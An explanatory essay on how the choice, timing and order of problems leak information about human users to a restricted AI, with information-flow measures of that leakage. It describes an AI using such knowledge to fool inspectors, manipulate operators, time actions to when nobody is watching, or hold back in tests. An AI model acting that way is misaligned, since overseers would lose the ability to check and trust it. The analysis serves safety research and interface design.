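# How the choice of problems and answers leaks information about humans to a restricted AI

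## Why a formal interface still tells an AI about its users

Some proposals for using very capable AI safely depend on keeping it ignorant of people. Its operators would give it problems in a formal language, such as a theorem to prove or a schedule to optimise, and receive answers that a computer can check. An AI confined to one technical field and kept from learning about people or itself is called a domain-restricted AI. Proponents hope it can do useful work without forming a human model, meaning any internal representation that lets an AI predict what people want, believe, approve or do.

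People still operate a formal interface. They choose the problems, decide when and in what order to send them, and keep some answers while discarding others. These choices depend on what the users want and how they work, so an AI that sees the choices can infer things about the users even if the formulas never mention a human being. Leakage is how much a record of such choices improves an observer's knowledge of some fact about the users, usually measured in bits.

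### The case for keeping people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, set out the argument for avoiding human models. Most concrete safety plans of the time had an AI learn what people want from their statements, behaviour or approval. Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out that an AI trained this way learns only a proxy for what people want. For example, it might learn to predict very accurately whether a person would say yes to a described outcome. A strong optimiser can then find outcomes that the person would say yes to but would not want on reflection.

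Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a mass transit system for a new city. An AI's builders are fairly confident, but not certain, that it is safe, so they run it in a sandbox on made-up city data, and then on more outlandish made-up data. The AI's designs look reasonable and include metrics and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision to give it the real city's data should depend heavily on whether the AI has a model of the people inspecting the designs. If it has none, a design that looks good is probably good, because the AI had no other way of making it look good.

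As a made-up example, suppose that half of an AI's designs are good, and that nine in ten good designs pass inspection. If the AI knows only about transport, the flaws in its bad designs mostly show, so only one in ten of them passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passing design is good is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. Now suppose the AI also knows what inspectors look for, and eight in ten of its bad designs pass. The chance falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, barely better than the 50% chance before inspection. The designs are no worse on average, but inspection now catches only two in ten of the bad ones instead of nine in ten.

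Kumar and Garrabrant say the builders want an "independent audit", and compare losing it to a student revising from past papers instead of studying the subject, which makes a high mark less and less reliable as evidence of what the student knows. They concede that the audit is never fully independent, because builders who keep rejecting and debugging systems will drift towards ones that fool them, but they consider that pressure weaker.

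A more mundane worry is that the first very capable system may not quite match its design, because somebody misunderstood the theory or made a mistake in the code. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want every system close to the intended one to be safe too. An error that turns a bounded task into unlimited optimisation is bad whatever the objective, but they think it is worse when the objective refers to human preferences. Their toy example is a flipped sign, which they consider much worse if it makes an AI pursue the opposite of what people want than if it makes an AI pursue the opposite of solving puzzles.

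OpenAI ran into a small version of this in 2019 while training its GPT-2 language model on human ratings. A code change reversed the sign of the reward. It also reversed the sign of the penalty that kept the model close to natural language, and because both were reversed, the text stayed fluent. The raters had been instructed to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The model could produce so precisely what the raters disliked only because their ratings had taught it what that was. One critic of the 2019 argument replied that nobody is likely to build a powerful optimiser around a fixed objective that no one can later correct. That is a fair answer to the catastrophic version of the worry, but it doesn't cover OpenAI's case, where the objective could be corrected but nobody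 was awake to notice the error.

A good psychological model of its operators would make it easier for an AI to manipulate them, hide its activity or break into a secured system, because it would know which mistakes they make, which loopholes they overlook and how they react. Kumar and Garrabrant go further and write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". A commenter replied with the example of a police data scientist who fits a simple statistical model to predict which crimes will go unsolved, and asked whether she should stop because her model is too close to one that plans the perfect crime.

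That is a good objection to the slogan, but Garrabrant's later version of the argument avoids it. By 2021 he had based the argument on oversight. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of hard work, people might learn to tell an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans. He saw no hope of telling an AI that models people honestly from one that models them in order to manipulate them. So the AI has to be kept from thinking about people at all, because nobody could check a narrower boundary. On this version, a leak does harm even if the AI never misuses it, since it helps the AI think about people, and its overseers cannot sort that thinking into safe and unsafe.

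### What gets through anyway

One difficulty Kumar and Garrabrant list is that "even seemingly 'independent' tasks leak at least a little information about their origins" in human motivation. A transit system is a clear example, because people will ride it and it is hard to see how anyone could specify the task without including the passengers. Puzzle solving is a subtler case. They write that even a highly abstract puzzle contains information about its designer, and more if the designer has tuned it to encode a problem about people.

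That last condition probably covers most of the interesting cases. A system that solves only abstract problems helps nobody until someone translates a real need into an abstract problem and translates the answer back. Kumar and Garrabrant raise this point when they ask how a solution to theorem proving, or to atomically precise manufacturing, would lead to a better future. A useful domain-restricted AI will therefore receive a steady supply of puzzles tuned to real needs.

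With every human word deleted, the transit problem is still a graph with a table of flows and a cost function to minimise. The flows peak twice in every 24 time steps and fall on two of every seven cycles. The cost function penalises delay more at some nodes than at others, limits the gradient of certain paths and rules out any solution above a fixed total. An observer that has read about cities will recognise commuters. Even an observer with no notion of a city can infer that something with a regular rhythm moves through the graph, that whoever set the problem cares about some of it more than the rest, and that they have a budget.

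The discussion so far covers only the content of one problem. Over time, the AI sees a transcript, which consists of the problems, their order and timing, and what happens to its answers. Information about the users can reach the AI through three channels.

First, an AI can learn about its users from the problems they select. A single lemma about prime numbers reveals little about them, but forty lemmas that all bear on the security of one cipher suggest that they are interested in that cipher. The AI can also draw inferences from what they never ask about.

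The order and timing of problems also reveal information about users. If a problem arrives twenty minutes after the answer it builds on, somebody had a plan and read the answer quickly. Long, regular gaps between requests suggest sleep and weekends, and a burst of requests followed by nothing looks like a deadline.

The third channel is which answers the users keep. The AI can infer this from later problems, without explicit feedback. If those problems build on its short proof and never on its long one, or if the users resubmit an earlier problem with one constraint added, the AI has evidence about what they disliked.

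All of these are side channels, unintended paths by which information escapes. They weaken the 2019 case to different degrees. A weekly rhythm does little to help an AI make a bad design look good, but the record of kept and discarded answers helps a great deal because it is a sample of the auditors' own judgement. That record also directly reduces the audit's independence. Timing matters more for manipulation and security, since it can show when someone is watching and how fast they respond.

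The risk also depends on how long the AI can retain what it learns about its users. Within a session, it can compare the current problem with earlier ones. If it keeps nothing afterward, it can do harm only by drawing a conclusion and acting on it before the session ends. If the operators let it keep something between sessions, evidence accumulates, even if the stored material looks harmless. For example, a library of proved lemmas is useful to a theorem prover, but it is also a fairly good record of what users have asked for.

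Information about users lasts longest when the AI acquires it through training. When operators retrain the system on past problems and verdicts, its parameters encode the patterns in them, and every later copy starts with those patterns. Retraining on verdicts also rewards whatever won approval, so the AI can become fitted to its judges without explicitly inferring anything about them.

The AI's earlier training also matters. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video made by humans. A language model trained on much of the internet already has a detailed model of people in general, even if it later receives only formal statements. It needs the transcript only to work out which people it is dealing with, and a few bits may help a lot with that.

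### The case against trying

Critics of the 2019 post mostly accepted its reasoning but doubted that it was useful. One long reply argued this in terms of bits. An AI could do an enormous number of things, and each bit of information about what people want halves that number, so twenty bits single out about one behaviour in a million. The most useful AI will be the one that gets the most of these bits and interprets them correctly. But an AI with a good idea of what people want understands people well, so it has a human model, perhaps an implicit one. The critic concluded that withholding the bits puts an artificial limit on what the system can do. Developers could accept that limit only with very strong global coordination, or if one developer were far enough ahead to give up some performance.

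The argument seems right for a general assistant but is less convincing for a theorem prover, because it counts all bits about the desired output as bits about people. A formal statement can be thousands of bits long and determine almost completely which proofs are acceptable, yet contain little information about its author. It still contains some, since the bits come from a person, as Kumar and Garrabrant had already granted.

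An experiment supports the critics on tasks that involve working alongside people. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2019) described it in *Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll Publish "Collaborating with Humans Requires Understanding Them"*. The researchers tested whether agents trained only by playing against themselves could cooperate with humans in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which players have to coordinate closely. Modelling humans was important, and even a naive human model brought a significant improvement. The result doesn't bear on solving equations, where there is no partner to predict.

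Rohin Shah, by then at DeepMind, made much the same distinction when he and Garrabrant debated the question in February 2021. He described human modelling as a matter of degree, on a scale from 0 to 10, and thought that the task mainly determines where a system falls on it. Physics and engineering need little modelling of people, while marketing needs a lot. He thought that how developers supply feedback matters less. For example, he saw no reason why iterated distillation and amplification, a method that trains an AI on the work of human experts who have AI helpers, could not produce an AI that was superb at physics but knew little about humans.

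Garrabrant answered that overseeing an AI teaches it about people, whatever the task. Someone who rewards only correct results can reveal little about themselves, but someone who also judges how the AI reached those results is applying human standards of good reasoning. Nobody has a way to judge reasoning that is independent of humans, so the AI picks up information about the judge. Shah agreed and said he had not appreciated this before the conversation. He guessed that feedback on process might increase the information about humans tenfold for a physics system, though he said he had made up the number. For a marketing system, he thought the increase might be 1%.

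The designer of a domain-restricted AI has to choose whether to give it feedback on its reasoning. Without feedback, the system has to learn to reason through something like an evolutionary search, and may end up thinking in ways its designer cannot follow. Feedback gives it some of the information about humans that the designer was trying to keep out. Garrabrant held that these risks differ in kind, and that researchers should study both approaches because he was satisfied with neither. Shah thought the approach based on human oversight was more than 100 times as likely to work. He granted that an AI confined to science might be safer than one trained with human oversight while it was only somewhat smarter than people. He was more afraid of the science AI if it became far smarter than that. A system with its own goals might seek resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside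 world and its people, and it could learn quickly.

Other commenters doubted that human-free systems are possible, because people build the hardware, choose the data and concepts, and are bad at telling their assumptions about the world from their assumptions about themselves. One suggested that only quantum field theory might count as knowledge free of human influence, and warned that pressure to reduce human modelling could produce systems that model humans less, but in implicit ways that are harder to see. A defender of the post replied that the purpose was to avoid particular hazards, and that a definition of "human-independent" that excludes everything except fundamental physics is wrong.

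I find that reply persuasive, and it turns the matter into one of degree.

The same question came up in the 2021 debate, when a participant objected that even humans who only solve equations leave side channels. Garrabrant agreed that they do in theory and that this would be a worry in the limit, but he hoped one could get far enough to obtain something valuable before those channels interfered. Nobody in the exchange estimated how far that is. The only figure either man gave for the flow of human information into such a system was a tenfold difference, which Shah made up.

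## Measuring leakage in bits

Replacing Shah's guess with a calculation requires a definition of how much an observer has learned. Researchers in quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measure how much a program's visible output reveals about its secret input. Their definitions also apply when the secret is a fact about an institute and the output is the series of problems it sends to an AI.

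### Priors, channels and mutual information

X denotes the secret, and Y denotes what the observer sees, which may be one problem or a whole transcript. The observer's prior gives a probability P(x) to each possible value x of the secret. A channel is a table of the probabilities P(y|x), in which each row lists how likely each observation is given one value of the secret.

Take an institute that works on either batteries or submarines. The observer's prior gives each purpose a probability of 50%. The institute sends problems of two types, A and B, in proportions that depend on its purpose:

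| Purpose | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 60% | 40% |
| Submarines | 40% | 60% |

If the first problem is of type A, the probability of batteries rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20), or 60%, by Bayes' rule. A type B problem raises the probability of submarines to 60% in the same way.

Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, turns this change into bits:

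H(X) = Σ P(x) log₂(1/P(x)), summed over every x

A secret with only one possible value has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin has 1 bit, and a random 32-bit number has 32 bits. Mutual information is the average fall in entropy once the observer has seen Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) = Σ P(y) H(X|Y=y)

The observer's belief about the institute's purpose starts with an entropy of 1 bit. After seeing one problem of either type, the observer gives one purpose a 60% probability and the other 40%, which lowers the entropy to 0.971 bits. The mutual information between one problem's type and the purpose is therefore 0.029 bits, about 3% of the initial entropy.

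### Why the average can mislead

By 2009 researchers were converging on mutual information as the measure of leakage. Geoffrey Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), argued that it gives poor guarantees against the basic threat that an observer guesses the secret correctly in one try. His counterexample, which he states for many lengths and is given here for 64-bit numbers, is a pair of programs that each read a random secret number.

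The first program prints the number if it is divisible by 8 and prints 1 otherwise. The second program always prints the last nine bits of the number.

The second program leaks 9 bits of mutual information, and the first leaks 8.17. One time in eight, the first program reveals all 64 bits, which contributes 8 bits to the average. The rest of the time it reveals only that the number is not divisible by 8, which contributes another 0.17. Judged by mutual information, the first program is slightly safer.

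But an observer of the first program can guess the secret correctly at least one time in eight. An observer of the second is still missing 55 bits, so a guess has one chance in 2⁵⁵, or about one in 36 million billion, of being right. The first program's average leakage is modest because the program reveals the whole secret in one case out of eight and almost nothing in the other seven.

Something similar could happen to an institute if seven of every eight problems it sends are generic equations and the eighth contains the exact dimensions of a hull.

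Mutual information is not enough to work out the risk of a correct guess accurately. Fano's inequality gives a minimum probability of error from the entropy that remains, but Smith shows that this minimum can be far below the true probability. If a program reveals 5 bits of a random 32-bit number, the inequality puts the chance of a wrong guess at 81% or more, when the true figure is above 99.999999%. The inequality can't be strengthened much in general, because it is nearly exact for the program that sometimes prints the whole number.

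Smith's alternative starts from the risk itself. He defines the vulnerability of a secret as the probability of its likeliest value, which is the observer's chance of success with one guess:

V(X) = the largest P(x)

V(X|Y) = Σ, over every y, of the largest P(x) P(y|x)

The second line is the average chance of success after the observer has seen Y. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the improvement:

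min-entropy leakage = log₂( V(X|Y) / V(X) )

On this measure the first program leaks about 61 bits and the second still leaks 9.

For the institute, one problem raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 60%, a factor of 1.2. The min-entropy leakage is therefore log₂ 1.2, or 0.26 bits, which is nine times the mutual information. The two measures differ because, near an even prior, mutual information shrinks with the square of the shift in belief, while min-entropy leakage shrinks in proportion to the shift. If the institute's proportions were 55/45 instead of 60/40, mutual information would fall to a quarter, about 0.007 bits, but min-entropy leakage would fall only by about half, to 0.14 bits.

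Min-entropy leakage also misses some information. Suppose the observer starts out 90% sure that the institute works on batteries. A type A problem makes it 93% sure and a type B problem makes it 86% sure. Its best guess is batteries in both cases, and on average that guess is still right 90% of the time. The min-entropy leakage is therefore zero, although the observer's beliefs have changed and the mutual information is about 0.01 bits. Six type B problems in a row would change the guess, so a designer who adds up the min-entropy leakage of each problem will underestimate the total.

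### What the observer stands to gain

Guessing the whole secret in one try is only one way to profit from a leak. Mário Alvim, Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis, Catuscia Palamidessi and Smith generalised the idea, as Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, explain. A gain function g(w, x) states what the observer gains by taking action w when the secret is x. It can reward a guess that is close to the secret, a guess at part of it, or success within several tries. Before seeing anything, the observer can expect at most

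V_g(X) = the largest value, over all actions w, of Σ P(x) g(w, x)

and one computes the figure after the observation in the same way, from the updated probabilities, and averages it over everything the observer might see. The leakage is again the logarithm of the ratio.

With a suitable gain function, we can measure how much a leak weakens the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to protect. Suppose, as a made-up example, that inspectors at a battery institute and a submarine institute overlook different flaws, and that an AI can disguise a bad design for one set of inspectors or the other. The design passes 80% of the time if the AI picks the right set and 10% of the time if it picks the wrong one. With no evidence, the AI picks correctly half the time, and 45% of its bad designs pass. After seeing a single problem, it picks correctly 60% of the time, and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 ×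 0.1 = 52% of them pass. The leakage is log₂(0.52/0.45), or 0.21 bits, and seven more bad designs in every hundred get past inspection.

An observer's actual chance of guessing a secret is often more informative than the number of bits leaked. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give the example of a system that holds a random 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users and reveals one of them. The chance of guessing the entire list rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. The chance of guessing one user's password, if the observer can choose the user, rises from about one in a thousand to certainty. Both chances increase by a factor of 2¹⁰, so both leaks count as 10 bits, but only the second matters in practice. The paper therefore also defines an additive leakage, which is the difference between the chances before and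 after the leak instead of their ratio.

Choosing a gain function requires a judgement about the threat. *Posterior vulnerability and leakage*, a chapter of the textbook *The Science of Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020), notes that the choice can vary with who is protecting the secret and which adversary they face. For a domain-restricted AI, the choice would be hard to settle in advance because the designers don't know what the system would want to do with the information.

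### Capacity and the counting bound

Designers may not know the observer's prior either, so they can use capacity, which is the largest leakage that a channel allows under any prior. For min-entropy leakage, capacity is the logarithm of the sum of each column's largest entry in the channel's table. Both of the institute's columns have a largest entry of 0.6, so the sum is 1.2 and the capacity is 0.26 bits, the same as the leakage under the even prior.

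This quantity is called min-capacity. Alvim and colleagues recount a result known as the Miracle Theorem, which shows that min-capacity is an upper limit on leakage for every prior and every gain function with values between 0 and 1. One problem from the institute therefore cannot improve the observer's expected gain by more than a factor of 1.2, whatever the observer is trying to achieve. The made-up AI with the bad designs improved its success by a factor of 1.16.

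Calculating capacity requires the whole table, but a cruder upper limit requires only the number of possible transcripts. If there are N of them, the leakage is at most log₂ N bits.

The proof for min-entropy leakage starts from V(X|Y), which is a sum with one term for each transcript y. That term is the largest value of P(x) P(y|x) over all x. Since P(y|x) is at most 1, each term is at most the largest P(x), which is V(X). There are N transcripts, so V(X|Y) is at most N × V(X), and the leakage, log₂ of V(X|Y)/V(X), is at most log₂ N. The same proof works for any gain function without negative values, because multiplying a gain by P(y|x) cannot increase it.

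Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). This is at most H(Y), since entropy is never negative. H(Y) is the average of log₂(1/P(y)), which is at most the logarithm of the average of 1/P(y), because the logarithm curves downwards. That average is Σ P(y) × 1/P(y), which equals N if every transcript has some chance of occurring, so I(X;Y) is at most log₂ N.

Some channels reach this limit. Smith proves that if every value of the secret is equally likely and the secret fully determines the output, the min-entropy leakage is exactly the logarithm of the number of outputs. His example is an election with two candidates in which each voter is equally likely to choose either. With six voters, the published tally has seven possible values, so it leaks log₂ 7, about 2.8 bits. The chance of guessing all six ballots rises from 1 in 64 to 7 in 64.

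A designer can lower the limit on leakage by hiding detail. Suppose the observer sees only the types of ten problems, each of type A or B. If it sees the types in order, there are 1,024 possible transcripts and the limit is 10 bits. If it sees only how many problems were of type A, there are 11 possible transcripts and the limit is about 3.5 bits.

The count must include everything the AI can see. If the AI can see the time of day at which a problem arrives, to the second, N is multiplied by 86,400 and the limit rises by 16.4 bits. A freely written problem 1,000 bits long has a limit of 1,000 bits, which is too high to be informative. The limit becomes useful when users must pick from a fixed menu. A menu of 16 problems allows at most 4 bits per choice.

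Even a tight limit does little to protect a small secret. The institute's purpose is only one bit, so a transcript with two possible values can reveal it completely. Having proportions of 60/40 rather than 100/0 protects the institute, but the counting bound doesn't depend on those proportions.

### A prior over ways humans might have been

An institute's purpose is a convenient secret because we can easily imagine it being different, which is harder to do with the general facts of human psychology. In a 2021 post, *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered hiding these facts from an AI. He worried that an AI trained to answer questions may learn to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly. If it knew too little about humans to make that prediction, honesty might be easier to learn.

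Christiano expected some leakage in any case, because the things people make show how they reason. He wrote that "moderate amounts of leakage might be fine" but that he would be uncomfortable relying on this. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI understood people well.

A comment under the post describes how designers might try to keep the AI ignorant. They train a second system, the adversary, to extract the forbidden facts from the AI's internal states, and they train the AI so that the adversary fails. This test is meaningful only if the adversary doesn't already know the facts. Mutual information meets this condition by treating the secret as a random variable that the adversary never observes directly. But the comment points out that when the secret is what humans are like, nobody can run the whole training process many times in worlds where humans are different.

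The institute's purpose passes this test easily. An experimenter can toss a coin to decide whether a team chooses problems for batteries or for submarines, then ask an adversary to guess the result from the problems alone. The adversary cannot have memorised the result of the toss. With a thousand tosses, the experimenter could estimate the adversary's success rate to within about three percentage points. This gives only a lower limit on the leakage, since a cleverer adversary might do better.

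Facts that vary from person to person also avoid the difficulty. Inspectors differ in native language, working hours and patience with long proofs, so an experimenter can draw inspectors at random from a real population. This does not work for traits that everyone shares, because there is no control group of people who never get tired or whose working memory holds forty items. If an adversary says humans tire after a few hours, it may have extracted this from the AI or already known it.

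The comment considers limiting the adversary's time or computing power so that it can't learn about humans by itself, but the AI might then know the facts and hide them from such a weak adversary. An experimenter could also replace the humans with artificial users whose memory and tastes are set at random. That would create a real random variable, but the experiment would measure leakage only about the artificial users, and only for the kinds of variation the experimenter built in.

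Probabilities can describe an observer's uncertainty, so the AI's own beliefs about humans can serve as the prior, and nobody needs to rerun history. This works as a definition, and it sensibly implies that a transcript leaks little about human psychology to a system that already knows people from the internet. If the designers instead used their own knowledge and put all the probability on humans as they are, the entropy would be zero and, by this measure, no transcript could leak anything.

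Using the AI's beliefs as the prior leaves two obstacles to measuring leakage. No one can reliably read those beliefs out of a trained system, and the channel's table needs a row for every kind of human in the prior, stating how often they would have sent each problem. One could fill in the rows for batteries and submarines by counting the problems of real institutes, but there are no problems to count for humans with a different psychology.

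Gain functions help with part of this because they let the experimenter keep the inspectors the same and vary whether the AI sees a transcript. The experimenter gives the transcript to one copy of the AI and withholds it from another. If the first copy gets more bad designs past the inspectors, the difference estimates how much the transcript helped. The experiment needs no distribution over humans, since it measures success against the actual inspectors. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) similarly distinguishes the belief on which an adversary acts from the baseline used to evaluate it. But the experiment requires asking an AI to deceive its inspectors, and an AI that chose to hold back would make the leak look small. The experiment also covers only the kinds of deception that the experimenter thought to test.

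Worst-case capacity depends least on the prior. Alvim and colleagues prove that a channel's capacity also limits what it reveals about any other secret correlated with its input, however strong the correlation. If human nature influenced the institute's problems only through the choice between batteries and submarines, one problem could leak at most 0.26 bits about human nature. But people's habits also affect which lemma they ask for first and which constraint they forget, and the 0.26-bit limit doesn't cover what those details reveal.

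The counting bound still holds, because it depends only on the number of possible transcripts and doesn't require rows for hypothetical humans. If the AI sees only which of 16 problems was chosen, one choice reveals at most 4 bits about the institute, its staff and the human species combined. Five choices raise the limit to 20 bits, the amount in the 2019 critic's example.

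## How small leaks add up over many queries

One problem from the two-purpose institute leaks 0.029 bits, which raises the observer's confidence in its guess from 50% to 60%. Real users send hundreds of problems, and an observer can interpret each one in light of all the earlier ones. How much it learns in total depends on how the separate leaks combine.

### The chain rule

Suppose the observer sees a problem Y₁ and then a problem Y₂. Its uncertainty about the secret falls from H(X) to H(X|Y₁), and then to H(X|Y₁,Y₂). The total fall is the sum of the two steps. The same argument for n problems gives the chain rule for mutual information:

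I(X; Y₁,…,Yₙ) = Σ I(X; Yᵢ | Y₁,…,Yᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to n

Each term is what problem i adds for an observer who has already seen the earlier ones. The rule always holds, but it doesn't let a designer measure each problem on its own and add up the results. A problem's leakage in isolation differs from its term in the chain rule as follows:

I(X; Yᵢ | earlier) = I(X; Yᵢ) + I(Yᵢ; earlier | X) − I(Yᵢ; earlier)

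The subtracted quantity, overlap, is how much the observer could already predict about this problem from the earlier ones. The added quantity, dependence, is how strongly the problems are related to one another even for someone who knows the secret.

If the institute picks each problem independently once its purpose is settled, the dependence is zero, and the total leakage is at most the sum of the separate leakages. The two are equal only if the overlap is also zero, for example because one problem bears on the institute's purpose and the next on an unrelated secret.

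Problems that leak nothing individually can leak information together if they depend on each other. Suppose a battery institute finishes one line of work before starting another, so its problems come in matching pairs, AA or BB with equal chances. A submarine institute alternates between two teams, so it sends AB or BA, also with equal chances. Each problem is of type A half the time for both institutes, so on its own it leaks nothing about which institute sent it. The pair leaks the full bit, because only the battery institute sends matching problems. A designer who tested the problems one at a time and added up the results would wrongly conclude that the pair leaks nothing.

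### A hundred problems from one institute

In the original institute example, the proportions are 60/40 or 40/60, the prior is even and the problems are independent. The observer knows both possible proportions, so its best strategy is to guess batteries if most problems are type A, guess submarines if most are type B, and toss a coin if there is a tie.

| Problems seen | Sum of separate leakages (bits) | Actual mutual information (bits) | Chance of a correct guess |
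|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 73% |
| 50 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 92% |
| 100 | 2.9 | 0.92 | 98% |
| 200 | 5.8 | 0.99 | 99.8% |

After 100 problems, a submarine institute will have sent about 40 of type A, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The observer guesses wrong only if that number reaches about 50, which is about two standard deviations above 40. The exact chance of a wrong guess is 2.2%.

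For ten problems, adding up the leaks from each one gives a decent approximation of the total. By the 35th problem, the sum has passed 1 bit, which is all the information there is about the institute's purpose. At 100 problems, the sum gives an upper limit of 2.9 bits, which is correct but useless, because a 1-bit secret can't leak more than 1 bit.

To see how fast the error falls, note that for any transcript y the observer guesses the likelier purpose, so it is wrong with the probability of the less likely one. Adding this up over all transcripts gives

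error = Σ min( ½P(y|batteries), ½P(y|submarines) )

The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product. Replacing each minimum with that square root gives an upper limit, and because the problems are independent, the sum over whole transcripts splits into n identical factors, one for each problem:

error ≤ ½ × ( √(0.6 × 0.4) + √(0.4 × 0.6) )ⁿ = ½ × 0.9798ⁿ

At 100 problems the limit is 6.5%, about three times the true figure, and it halves with every 34 further problems.

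Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini (2014), in *Asymptotic information leakage under one-try attacks*, treat the general case, in which an observer makes one guess after n independent observations of a secret that stays the same. The error falls exponentially towards a floor. If every observation is possible under every value of the secret, the best rate is the Chernoff information between the two rows of the channel's table that are hardest to tell apart:

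C = −log₂ of the smallest value, over λ between 0 and 1, of Σ P₁(y)^λ P₂(y)^(1−λ)

For the institute, the sum is smallest at λ = ½, where it equals the 0.9798 above, so C is 0.029 bits. This is close to the mutual information for one problem, as it will be whenever the prior is even and the rows are close together. The explicit guarantee that Boreale and colleagues prove is much looser. For the institute, it includes a factor of (n+1)², so it is uninformative until n reaches several hundred. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2024), in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, later showed that the minimum Chernoff information sets the rate for a whole family of measures, including mutual information, min-entropy leakage and the leakage defined by gain functions.

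These results concern averages, and a particular transcript can leave the observer less sure than before. For example, a type A problem followed by a type B problem puts it back at 50%. Taylor and colleagues make the same point with a survey about criminal records that reverses one answer in six at random. In that survey, the reader learns nothing from a "no" followed by a "yes" from the same person.

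Leakage also levels off, and can do so well below the entropy of the secret. Suppose the institute might have any of four purposes with equal probability, and that batteries and drones both produce the 60/40 mixture while submarines and pumps both produce 40/60. The observer can't distinguish batteries from drones, however many problems it sees. Its chance of guessing the purpose correctly rises from 25% towards a limit of 50%, so the min-entropy leakage approaches 1 bit out of a possible 2. Boreale and colleagues prove that, in general, if all values of the secret are equally likely, the leakage approaches the logarithm of the number of distinct rows in the table.

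This suggests making the rows alike as a defence, but nearly alike is not enough if the observer sees enough problems. If the proportions were 51/49 and 49/51, the observer would need about 10,000 problems to reach 98%, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the gap. Mathematicians who write their problems by hand would take a long time to send that many, but software could send 10,000 subproblems overnight.

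All of these figures depend heavily on the assumption that the choices are independent. If the institute sends its problems in runs of ten of the same type, 100 problems contain only ten independent choices, and the observer is right 73% of the time instead of 98%.

Repetition can reveal who sent a message in Crowds, an anonymity system from 1998. Each message passes through randomly chosen members, so a dishonest member who receives it can't be sure whether the person who passed it on also wrote it. Boreale and colleagues analyse a network of 20 honest and 5 dishonest members. When a dishonest member receives a message from an honest one, that person is the true sender 46.8% of the time and each of the other honest members 2.8% of the time. If the same person sends ten messages and a dishonest member receives each of them this way, the true sender should be the one who passed the message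 on four or five times, and any given other honest member less than once. Crowds normally prevents such repetition for this reason.

### The order of problems

When an institute draws its problems independently, only the number of each type can leak information about its purpose. The order can't, because every arrangement of 60 type A and 40 type B problems is equally likely whichever purpose it has. Köpf and Smith used this to tighten the counting bound, according to Boreale and colleagues. For any secret with equally likely values, 100 independent problems of two types leak at most log₂ 101 bits of min-entropy, about 6.7, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. With a menu of 16 problems, the same argument lowers the limit for 100 choices from 400 bits to 61.

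People do not choose order by rolling dice. Suppose a team has ten distinct problems and means to send them all. Which ten they are is already settled, but the team can still arrange them in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, so the order can carry up to log₂ 10!, or about 21.8 bits. By the chain rule this comes on top of whatever the choice of problems leaks:

I(X; set, order) = I(X; set) + I(X; order | set)

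The order of the problems can leak at most 21.8 bits. It would leak that much only if it depended on a secret with about 3.6 million equally likely values, each value led the team to use a different order, and the observer knew which order matched which value. The order leaks nothing if the team sorts the problems alphabetically, shuffles them randomly, or has only one possible order because each problem needs the answer to the one before.

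Ordinary habits fall in between. Suppose five of the ten problems belong to an urgent project and five to one that can wait. The team always sends the urgent ones first but shuffles the problems within each project. An observer who knows this habit learns which five are urgent. There are 252 ways to pick five problems out of ten, so if all are equally likely, the order leaks log₂ 252, or about 8 bits. The other 13.8 bits of the ceiling come from the shuffling and carry no information about the team. An observer who doesn't know the habit would learn less, at least until it had seen enough batches to work it out.

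The ceiling on what the order of the problems can leak rises faster than the number of problems. For 100 distinct problems it is about 525 bits, which is far too high to help decide whether an interface is safe. To get a useful limit, a designer has to remove the freedom to choose the order, for instance by having software put every batch in a fixed order before the AI sees it.

### When the AI's answers affect what comes next

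So far we have assumed that the observer only watches. A working AI also returns answers, and people take them into account when deciding what to do next, so the AI has some influence over what it will see.

Suppose a checker accepts proofs up to a maximum length, which is equally likely to be any whole number of pages from one to eight. An AI returns three proofs and sees whether the checker accepts each one. If it fixes the lengths in advance at three, five and seven pages, the results narrow the limit to one of four ranges and leak 2 bits. If it starts with five pages and chooses each later length based on the previous result, it learns the exact limit, which is 3 bits. An observer that uses earlier results to choose its next action is called adaptive. *Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets* (Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues, 2014) analysed several examples with a probabilistic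 programming language and also found that adaptivity increases what an adversary learns.

The counting bound still holds, because three accept-or-reject results allow only eight transcripts however the AI picks its proofs. Adding up leakages is harder, because a query's leakage depends on what the observer already knows. Asking whether the limit is exactly six pages leaks 0.54 bits at the start, but a full bit once the observer has narrowed the limit to six or seven. A safe total must therefore add up each query's capacity, which is its largest leakage under any prior, rather than its leakage under the observer's starting prior. The exponential law has no neat counterpart either, and Boreale and colleagues remark that the long-run behaviour in the adaptive case "seems very difficult to characterize".

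Feedback also raises the question of whether everything the AI can predict about its users counts as leakage. Suppose an AI's proof uses one of two techniques, each equally likely, and the team's next aim, which they don't disclose, is always to extend whichever technique they received. The AI can then name the team's aim with certainty. The mutual information between the team's aim and the transcript is 1 bit, even though the team disclosed nothing.

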